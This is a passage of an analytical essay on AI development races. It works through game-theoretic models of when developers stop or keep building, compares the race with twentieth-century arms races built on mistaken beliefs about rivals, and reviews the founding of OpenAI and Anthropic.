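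Outsiders can make matters worse by talking. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who knows how aggressive country A is and wants it to act aggressively, but can only send a public message. In equilibrium, the extremist sends one only when A would otherwise have stayed peaceful but could be frightened into aggression. The message makes country B very likely to act aggressively, and A follows.

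Silence is harmful too, because B infers from it that A is not one of these easily frightened moderates, and so has more reason to suspect that A is aggressive by choice. Both countries would be better off without the extremist, even if A already shared the extremist's aims. The paper gives Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000 as a real example of provocation. An adviser or investor who wanted an AI company to race might have a similar effect by announcing that the company was about to do so, if rivals believed that this person had inside knowledge.

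The same paper also considers some countries that always stay peaceful. A country that might face one of them has less to fear, and this starts a cascade in the opposite direction. The simple AI game almost rules out such developers, but they could exist if a second project added to the danger, and a few of them might calm the others.

### Shared evidence and later moves

These calculations assume that developers' estimates are independent of one another. Independence is more plausible for differences in ambition or domestic politics than for estimates of *p*, which developers base on much the same evidence. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their model with one by Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in which players see the true payoffs with a little noise. Each player then chooses the move that would be best against a rival equally likely to make either move. In the simple AI game, that means building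 whenever the risk appears to be below about 18%.

Shared evidence can therefore make a race more likely. Suppose the true risk could be anywhere from 8% to 48%, and both developers can measure it almost exactly. They would both build whenever the risk was below 18%, which is about a quarter of the time. If their estimates were independent over the same range, only 7% of developers would build. A developer that measures the risk at 15% knows the other's figure is close to 15% too, so it can't count on its rival being much more cautious.

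The examples also ignore what developers could learn from one another. If the estimates in the narrow group are all imperfect measurements of one risk, developers could pool them and arrive at about 10.9%. Nobody would then build regardless of what the others did, so the fear of such a rival wouldn't arise. If the average were below 10%, however, pooling could lead developers to build regardless. A rival's decision to build is also some evidence that it has found the risk to be low, although a careful developer may reasonably suspect a mistake instead.

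Finally, each player in these games moves only once. Real developers can watch one another for months and change course, so visible restraint might reduce their doubts about each other before anyone has built the most dangerous systems. But restraint might also give a mistaken rival time to get ahead, so a careful developer has to decide how long it can safely wait.

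## Stopping first when the rival may never stop

A developer that stops first can't be sure that its rival will follow. It may fall behind while the danger continues, and if the rival never stops, the sacrifice achieves nothing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how much a developer must trust its rival to follow before stopping is worth the risk. In their main example, surprisingly little trust is enough, but the amount needed rises steeply when the assumptions change.

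### A race with no finishing line

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed. Each can stop at any time but cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The danger depends only on the more advanced technology, so a second firm close behind adds nothing to it. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

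Unlike the games in earlier sections, this race has no winner. If neither firm ever stops, disaster is certain.

In the version with a committed racer, a firm with technology *x* whose rival has technology *y* earns profit at the rate

e^(α*x* − β*y*).

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. Disaster arrives at rate λ while the race continues, and firms discount future profits at rate *r*. Fudenberg and Koh set α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and *r* = 0.1. They do not specify a unit of time, but if the unit is a year, the race has a 63% chance of ending in disaster within the first year.

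When a firm stops, its rival finds out after a random lag. News arrives at rate ω, so the lag averages 1/ω years. The news is always true, but it does not include when the firm stopped. Until the news arrives, the rival cannot tell whether the firm is still racing or has already stopped.

### Full trust and instant news

Suppose first that each firm knows its rival is rational and sees immediately when the rival stops. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue only while progress raises its profit faster than the danger threatens it, that is, while α is greater than λ.

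Suppose λ starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 40% a year. It reaches 0.5 after about 2.3 years, and both firms stop then. If one stops at that point, the other sees it at once and no longer gains by continuing. Each firm can therefore stop without fear of being left behind.

Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, with full trust and instant news, competition takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it always wrongly believed its rival was about to stop. These two limits are the same in the illustration and close in several of the paper's other examples.

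Stopping at this point may be far too late for everyone else. The chance of disaster in the first 2.3 years is 53%. Firms accept this risk because a disaster costs them only their future profits.

In the illustration, a firm that thinks the danger is half its true size will stop after 4.0 years instead of 2.3. Even if the other firm knows the true danger, it does better to keep going too, because its own progress adds no danger while its rival is still advancing. One firm's mistake therefore keeps both racing for another 21 months. If they survive the first 2.3 years, the chance of disaster in those extra months is 71%.

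### When news travels slowly

From here on, λ is 1, as in the paper's example. This is above α, so each firm would want to stop as soon as it knew its rival had stopped. The table shows what a firm can expect from different courses of play, as a multiple of its current annual profit. The average lag is two years (ω = 0.5).

| What happens | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms race forever | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
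| The firm stops and its rival never does | *U* = 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| The firm stops first and its rival stops on hearing the news | *U* + ω(1/*r* − *U*)/(ω + *r* + λ + β) | 3.24 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm races on until it hears the news | (*r* + ω)/[*r*(ω + *r* + λ − α)] | 5.45 |
| Both firms stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |

A steady profit of 1 a year, discounted at 10%, is worth 10. Racing forever is worth much less because disaster will probably come soon. If a firm stops and its rival never does, the outcome is worth 0.44 less to the firm than racing forever, because its profit shrinks while the danger continues.

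If one developer stops, a rational rival will stop too once it hears the news. With a two-year average lag, the news has only a one-in-three chance of arriving before a disaster. Even so, stopping first is worth 3.24, nearly three times as much as racing forever.

Slower news makes stopping first less attractive, and it is no better than racing forever when

ω ≤ *r*α/(λ − α + β) = 1/15.

Endless racing is therefore an equilibrium at an average lag of fifteen years or more, even between two rational firms that trust each other completely. A firm that stopped alone would fall behind, and disaster would almost certainly come before its rival could respond. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium, so slow news does not make endless racing inevitable.

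When the lag is shorter than fifteen years, every equilibrium between two trusted rational firms ends with both stopping, but each would like the other to stop first. With a two-year lag, a firm's expected payoff is 5.45 if its rival has already stopped and 3.24 if it must stop first, so both may delay. With a one-month lag, the payoffs are 9.60 and 9.06, and the advantage of stopping second is too small to justify much delay. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the lag is short enough, the expected delay is at most roughly proportional to it.

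### How much trust a firm needs

Suppose each firm might be a committed racer that never stops, whatever its rival does. Economists call this a "crazy type", but a mistaken developer can behave the same way. If it estimates λ at 0.4 when the true value is 1, it believes that progress will always raise its profit faster than the danger threatens it, so it keeps going even after its rival has stopped.

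Let *t* be a firm's trust, the probability it gives to its rival being rational. Suppose that the rival will not stop until it hears that the firm has. Stopping first then gains the firm 3.24 − 1.18 = 2.07 if the rival is rational and costs it 0.44 if the rival is committed. It is better than racing forever when

*t* ≥ 0.44/(0.44 + 2.07) = 17%.

Firms can manage with less trust if they both plan to stop on the same date. A firm would then be tempted to race on until it had proof that its rival had really stopped. Against a rational rival, waiting for proof is worth 5.45, while stopping as planned is worth 10. The firm loses by waiting because there is a two-in-three chance that it causes a disaster before the proof arrives. Against a committed racer, no proof ever comes, and by waiting the firm avoids the 0.44 cost of an unanswered stop. It therefore keeps to the plan when

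*t* ≥ 0.44/(0.44 + 4.55) = 9%.

These thresholds divide trust into three zones.

- Below 9%, every equilibrium leads to disaster. A rational firm always does better to wait than to stop, so neither firm ever stops.
- Between 9% and 17%, two rational firms may both stop immediately or both race forever. Each would stop if it expected the other to stop at the same time, but neither will go first.
- Above 17%, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected its rival to wait for news would rather stop first.

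Even when trust is above 17%, two rational firms might both hold out forever, each hoping that the other will stop first. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the probability of this is at most 71% when trust is 20%. The limit falls to 24% when trust is 30%, 4% when it is 50%, and less than 0.1% when it is 90%.

The limit falls so quickly because both firms must hold out. Let *o* be the odds that the rival is rational, *t*/(1 − *t*), and let *o\** be those odds at the upper threshold, about 0.21. If one firm were more likely than *o\**/*o* to hold out forever, the other would eventually no longer expect its rival to stop first. It would then stop, because the odds that its rival was rational and would stop in response would still be above *o\**. Endless racing therefore requires each firm's chance of holding out forever to be at most *o\**/*o*, so the chance that both do is at most (*o\**/*o*)².

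### What stopping cannot do

Whatever the careful firm does, a committed racer continues until disaster strikes, which takes one year on average in the example. The thresholds show when it is worth trying to stop the race, even if success is very unlikely. A firm with 17% trust that stops first has about a 6% chance of averting disaster, because its rival must be rational and must also hear the news in time. The attempt is worthwhile only because the alternative is so bad.

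Higher trust reduces the danger but does not remove it. If each firm has an independent 50% chance of being a committed racer, disaster is certain in at least 75% of cases, even if rational firms stop immediately. The chance of success also falls with more rivals. If a developer has nine rivals and believes each has an independent 10% chance of being a committed racer, it should put the chance that none of them is one at only 39%.

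If the careful firm knew that its rival was committed, its best choice in the model would be to race too, because it would earn slightly more before the disaster without making the disaster more likely. Like the entry condition, this result depends on the assumption that a second project adds no danger.

### Why so little trust is enough

In the example, racing forever is worth so little that a firm has almost nothing to lose by stopping. Stopping leaves it 0.44 worse off if the rival never stops, while a successful joint stop is worth 8.8 more than endless racing. The next table varies the level of danger and the discount rate but keeps the average lag at two years.

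| Assumptions | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9% | 17% |
| Less danger (λ = 0.6) | 45% | 38% |
| Less patience (*r* = 0.3) | 19% | 47% |
| Both changes | 64% | 90% |

The low thresholds therefore depend heavily on the numbers chosen. In the last row, firms need far more trust because racing is less ruinous and future profits matter less, even though the chance of disaster in the first year of racing is still 45%. The original example also violates one of the paper's conditions, that *r* be greater than α − β, or 0.25. The formulas still give finite values, but only the two rows with *r* = 0.3 satisfy the condition.

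The model also leaves out the outcome that advocates of racing fear most, in which a rival wins safely and uses its power against the loser. In the model, a committed racer always destroys everyone, including itself. Suppose a developer dreaded a rival's victory so much that it would lose 2 instead of 0.44 by stopping when the rival didn't. With nothing else changed, it would need 49% trust to stop first and 31% to stop together.

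Stronger competition can make stopping easier in this model. If β rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the thresholds fall to about 6% and 13%. A rival's progress then does more harm to a firm that stops, but it also harms a firm that keeps racing, so both have less to gain from a long race. In the simple game, a lower *L* has the opposite effect because it reduces the payoff from holding more than the payoff from building.

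Another assumption is that the danger ends when both firms stop. If the technology remained dangerous after development ended, firms would care about how fast the risk was growing rather than how large it already was. Fudenberg and Koh find that a uniformly higher risk could then prolong the race, because firms that might lose everything anyway would have less to protect. In the earlier illustration, where λ starts at 0.2 and grows at 40% a year, even a firm whose rival had already stopped would never want to stop if the risk persisted afterwards.

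### Faster news can help or hurt

Better monitoring changes the two thresholds in opposite directions. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because its rival responds sooner. But when both firms plan to stop together, faster news makes cheating safer, because a firm that secretly keeps racing soon gets proof that its rival has stopped. The following figures use the original example.

| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
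|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7% | 68% |
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

Suppose trust is about 8%. With a lag of more than about 2.3 years, two rational firms can stop together. If better monitoring cuts the lag to between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium leads to disaster. Firms are then tempted to wait for proof, but the news arrives too slowly for either to risk stopping first. If the lag falls below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, at least among firms that barely trust each other.

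The middle zone disappears once the lag is shorter than about thirteen months. With a six-month lag and 10% trust, for example, firms can't rely on a shared stopping date, but one can stop first and the other can follow when it finds out. An arrangement that specifies which firm stops first would then need less trust than one that requires both to stop at once.

At the other extreme, the threshold for stopping together stays at 7% whenever the lag is longer than four years. Proof then takes too long to be worth waiting for indefinitely. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm with trust below 7% would race on for a limited time and then stop without proof. Its rival would be tempted to do the same, so the shared date would not hold.

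Even if firms learn instantly when a rival stops, the threshold for stopping first never falls below about 5%. The firm that stops first must still trust its rival to follow, because it cannot know whether the rival ever will. These results assume that stopping is permanent. A firm that could resume might threaten to do so if its rival kept going, which would change what an agreement could achieve.

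### Reputation and secret capabilities

The committed racer comes from an older idea about reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of several towns, one after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than tolerating it. If everyone knows this, the store has no reason to fight in the last town, so fighting in the town before would deter no one, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. But if there is a small chance that the store likes to fight, even an ordinary store may fight early on to scare off later competitors.

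A small doubt about the other side changes how rational players behave in both models, but a reputation for toughness is much less useful in the AI race. The store gains from its reputation because competitors back down. A firm that thinks its rival is committed to racing has no reason to stop, because stopping alone is worth 0.74 and racing is worth 1.18. A developer that pretended it would never slow down might therefore persuade a careful rival to race forever.

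A rational developer can also acquire this reputation by accident. Suppose that a firm starts with 50% trust and expects a rational rival to have stopped on an agreed date. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, another two years of silence would reduce the firm's trust to 27%. Even if the rival stopped as agreed, it looks more and more like a committed racer until the news arrives.

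News about a rival's capabilities raises a different problem from news about whether it has stopped. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for performance in a race for a dangerous military technology, and compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

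Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that revealing capabilities can either lower or raise risk. States compete less when they discover a large gap between them, but can compete more when they discover that they are closely matched. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its lead is small has to cut safety to stay ahead.

Monitoring could avoid some of this danger if it confirmed that a project had stopped without revealing how far it had got. The signal in *Racing to Ruin* works this way because it omits the date of the stop. But if a stopped project can resume, a developer may also want to know how quickly its rival could catch up, which would require information about the rival's capabilities.

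## Past arms races built on mistaken beliefs about the rival

A developer can judge the danger of AI correctly and still race for no good reason if it is wrong about its rival. Governments made this mistake more than once in the twentieth century, and in some cases they kept building weapons after they discovered it.

### The security dilemma and the spiral

A state that arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbours less safe. If they arm in reply, the first state may end up in more danger than before. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

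In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis explained how the security dilemma can grow into a spiral. Leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume their rivals know it too. So when a rival arms out of fear, they see no innocent reason for the buildup and conclude that the rival is aggressive.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is determined to build, and then sees the rival buy an enormous number of chips. A determined rival would be certain to make this purchase. If the developer believes that a rival content to hold would do so only 5% of the time, its estimate rises to 83%. If it realises that a peaceful but frightened rival would do so 60% of the time, its estimate rises only to 29%. In the simple game with a 30% risk of catastrophe, a developer can tolerate up to a 74% chance that its rival will build, so the same purchase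 leads it to race in the first case but not in the second.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) shows that a spiral does not require this bias. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit cooperation. Even a rational state may arm if it cannot tell which kind of rival it faces, and its arming then gives the rival good reason to trust it less.

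Leaders can also make the reverse mistake and trust a rival that is arming. Jervis contrasted the spiral with Britain's situation in the 1930s, when concessions encouraged Germany. The two errors call for opposite remedies, because firmness worsens a spiral and reassurance encourages an aggressor to go further.

### The German atomic bomb

German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom, and the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would have a bomb before anyone else. He and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

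Germany decided against a similar effort in June 1942. According to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and materials. That same month, Arthur Compton warned his superiors that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German physicists knew what he knew and would draw the same conclusion. They did know most of it, but they reached a different conclusion.

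The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence thought the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while any evidence suggested otherwise. In November 1944, a scientific mission that followed Allied troops across Europe found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The Allies confirmed this the following spring, when they captured German laboratories and scientists.

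The project did not slow down, because its purpose had changed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined to deter Hitler, heard Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. Once it was clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory worked. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most scientists, in his view, were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. An intelligence officer forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

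*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) retells this history as a warning to people who work on AI. Belfield thinks the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, but that better intelligence in 1942 might have delayed nuclear weapons by perhaps a decade. This speculative estimate assumes that the United States would not have paid for such a project in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union, which learned a great deal from spying on the wartime project, would have taken much longer alone.

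A reader of the essay objected that this was hindsight, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the project. That is a good defence of the decision in 1941, but a much weaker one for 1944, when the chance had almost gone.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States was due to have 65 of its Atlas missiles in 1961. Planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most American bombers on the ground.

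*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of CIA histories and documents, includes a later comparison of the forecasts made around the end of 1959 with the launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

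There was very little evidence for the ICBM forecasts. A few years earlier, analysts had predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because they thought the Soviet Union would want that many to attack the United States. CIA economists undermined the prediction by studying the numbers painted on the planes' tails, which showed that the factory made the planes in batches of five instead of ten. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan says that Air Force intelligence then essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. Air Force intelligence thus kept the assumption about Soviet aims despite the evidence against it.

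Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged Americans to overestimate his missile force. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, although its first model was too unwieldy to deploy widely. Some Americans also had reasons to believe him. A large Soviet force would justify a larger Air Force budget, and in 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. An executive at the company that made the Atlas missile told Senator Stuart Symington, who criticised the administration and hoped to become president, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, says in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he nevertheless believed the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith and misread thin data.

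Analysts who doubted the gap had to prove a negative. They calculated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they could find no trace of them. But spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles might have been somewhere else. The first successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 spy-plane flights over the country. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that the gap was a hoax. In September the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. (Belfield, following the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, has the 1961 estimate counting exactly four, but that figure came from later analysis.)

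The corrected estimate of Soviet missiles did not stop the American build-up. Time's *Defense: 200 on Target* reported that the United States had 200 combat-ready ICBMs, at least twice the estimated Soviet number, and aimed eventually to have more than 1,000. By then the programmes had budgets, contractors and supporters. President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, backed the new Minuteman missile. In his twenties, Ellsberg had declined to join RAND's generous pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. He later concluded that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on the wrong problem and made the world less safe.

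In October 1961, four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin, an American official revealed in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead in the arms race. Belfield suggests that Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation, and that it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

American estimates later became too low. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND had helped raise the alarm in the 1950s, complained that the United States had underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap. He called it a myth that the United States always overestimated them. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, for example, McNamara expected between 600 and 700 Soviet launchers in fiscal year 1968, up from a previous estimate of 514 to 582. Analysts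 recently embarrassed by a false alarm may be too slow to raise the next one.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Both the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. But Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and wrongly assumed that they would cheat, so the Soviet Union broke the treaty and built what Belfield calls the largest biological weapons programme in history.

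The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that could have corrected the Soviet belief that the United States was cheating, and American intelligence may have strengthened it. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that double agents had fed Moscow false hints of a secret American programme. The belief was also convenient for Soviet biologists, who wanted money for modern genetics and could get it from the military. Belfield therefore says only that fear of American cheating explains the Soviet programme "at least in part".

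Nixon publicly announced that he was ending the American biological weapons programme, but Soviet officials had no reason to take his word. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme, toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and saw that nothing was left. He soon resigned and emigrated, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the Soviet work in 1992. By then, the programme's main premise, that the Americans still had a programme of their own, had been false for two decades. In 1979, an accident at a Soviet plant in Sverdlovsk had released anthrax and killed more than 60 people.

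The United States made the opposite error and wrongly trusted its rival. It gave up its biological weapons and signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, which was secretly expanding its own arsenal. American officials suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk, but they learned the scale of the programme only when a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. The Soviet Union wrongly distrusted the United States under the same treaty, and inspections could have helped both countries.

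Belfield does not claim that such mistakes are typical. One reader pointed out that he had picked two cases that fit his argument and only briefly mentioned cases that don't, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would take a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it took four years. Belfield replied that he meant the stories to prompt people to check, and that nobody had yet counted cases to see which error is more common.

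### Checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Most of these races endangered the builder indirectly, by making war more likely. The atomic bomb briefly seemed to pose a more direct risk. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to other American physicists that a fission explosion might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air, and that the reaction might spread around the planet, causing the same loss whoever set off the bomb.

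The physicists calculated whether a fusion reaction could spread through the atmosphere. It could do so only if fusion released energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away. Hans Bethe found that ignition was extremely unlikely. In a fuller report, finished in 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that the losses exceeded the gains at any temperature the air might reach. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

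German physicists considered the same danger. Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction would stop, and Belfield lists this among the reasons for the June 1942 decision.

The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have abandoned the bomb if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. In the simple game, a threshold that low implies a loss more than 300,000 times as large as the prize. Compton was willing to apply it while he believed he was racing Hitler. It is unclear, though, how anyone could have measured so small a probability, and the 1946 report did not give one. Physicists with similar training later missed a reaction that more than doubled the yield of Castle Bravo.

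The episode is encouraging because the people who wanted the bomb checked whether it would destroy them. But they could start from known physics and compare two quantities. Developers of advanced AI have no such calculation for loss of control, so an honest check may produce a wide range of answers, and the most optimistic developer may go ahead.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Misjudging a rival has different consequences when building directly endangers the builder. In a prisoner's dilemma, a false alarm about a rival does a country no harm, because the country gains by arming even if its rival holds back. For AI developers above the threshold, a false alarm means building alone when both could have held back. The table uses the payoffs of the simple game.

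| Error | Cost at *p* = 12% | Cost at *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Building because of a false alarm | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Holding while the rival builds | 0.88 | 0.7 |

At a 12% risk, missing a real race does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. At 30%, the false alarm does nearly three times as much harm as missing a real race, and its harm is 2.7 instead of 2.0 if it frightens the rival into building as well. Cold War planners could say that it was better to be safe than sorry, but in AI that advice favors building at a 12% risk and holding back at 30%.

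Outsiders can observe more of an AI race than American analysts could see of Soviet rocketry in 1958. Companies sell access to their models, so rivals can test them within hours of release. Belfield suggests other signs of a sprint: leading researchers who stop publishing, the location and use of computing power, and government spending. Large data centres are also visible from space. But released models reveal only what developers choose to make public, photographs of a data centre do not show what is running inside it, and even an exact count of a rival's chips would not reveal its intentions.

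AI progress is easier to fake than missiles, because a company needs only an impressive demonstration, while Khrushchev had to hide the absence of missiles across the Soviet Union. Missy Cummings, an engineer cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a country could pretend to have an AI capability and lead others to spend heavily on trying to copy something unachievable.

The comparison is less exact for AI companies, which have stronger reasons than a secretive government to reveal what they can do, because they need customers. Their employees also change jobs and talk. But companies benefit from exaggeration, much as the Air Force and the makers of the Atlas missile did. A company that tells investors it is close to AGI, and tells its government that a foreign rival is close behind, may sincerely believe both claims.

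### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

Belfield thought in 2022 that a mistaken AI sprint would most likely start in the United States, out of fear of a Chinese project. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

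Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said AGI is his company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said AGI was certain and that the aim beyond it was superintelligence. Alibaba had already committed at least 380 billion yuan, more than $50 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. That December, Reuters described a secret Chinese state-backed effort to build the machines that make the most advanced chips.

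The leadership's public statements from the same year have a different emphasis. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet issued that August, aimed for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets fit a government that sees AI mainly as a way to modernise factories, hospitals and public services. DeepSeek also published the weights of its best-known model for anyone to download, which would be unusual in a secret race for a decisive weapon.

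Those who suspect a race can answer that a country short of advanced chips would emphasize applications whatever its long-term goal, and might change course once it had enough chips. They can also point out that the Soviet Union publicly signed a treaty and secretly broke it. But neither argument is evidence that the country is racing. Analysts who treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment cannot be proved wrong, as happened when some assumed that the missiles they could not find were hidden.

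The evidence from 2025 better supports the view that several Chinese companies were pursuing superintelligence while their government gave priority to adoption. The travel advice and the chip project fit either reading, since a state worried about American export controls would take both steps. But a government can change its mind within months, especially if it sees a rival racing, so this judgement needs constant updating. The data centres for a Chinese crash programme would at least be harder to hide than the handful of missiles that American analysts spent four years trying to count.

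## What AI companies and governments have said and done about racing

A developer that keeps building may think the danger is small, profit from building despite the danger, or fear that a rival will finish first. Outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart, and one company can have all of them. But what should make the company slow down depends on its reasons.

| Why the developer builds | What should slow it down |
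|---|---|
| It underestimates the danger | Evidence that its systems are dangerous, even if rivals carry on |
| It profits while others share the risk | Liability, taxes or anything else that makes building less profitable |
| It fears a rival | Good evidence that the rival has slowed down |

### The founding of OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk to say that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied within two hours that this was "probably worth a conversation". Altman and Musk founded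 OpenAI as a non-profit at the end of that year. The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints them.

In their emails, the founders wrote more about who would control AI than about whether Google misjudged its dangers. According to The Decoder, Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be "really bad news", because he thought it wanted one mind to rule the world. In September 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In the entry condition, this worry corresponds to a very low *L*, the value of a rival's safe win.

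Musk later gave a reason closer to the case of a rival who misjudges the stakes. He told Tucker Carlson in a 2023 interview that Google co-founder Larry Page had not taken AI safety seriously enough. By then Musk was preparing to compete with both Google and OpenAI, so the interview is weaker evidence of his motives in 2015 than emails from the time.

Rivalry also determined how much money the founders asked for. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending" and proposed announcing $1 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports that Musk ended up giving the non-profit under $45 million, while other donors gave it over $90 million. DeepMind may also have used money to compete. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history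 of mistrust* quotes Altman saying he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI.

A reader's comment on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a LessWrong post, blames Musk for dramatically heating up a race in which DeepMind previously had no real competition. This is somewhat exaggerated, since Musk himself was comparing OpenAI's budget with Facebook's. But OpenAI's founding eventually added more than one competitor. Several of its senior staff left and started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had also left, founded xAI in 2023. Three of the leading American developers therefore trace their origins to a project meant to keep Google from winning. Nobody knows how quickly Google would have developed AI without them.

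In the emails, Brockman and Sutskever also told Musk in 2017 that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. They admitted that they had not objected earlier partly because they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They compared this with the attitude of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

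### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Anthropic's founders entered a race that they thought others were running too carelessly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore set out to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would compete with it on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

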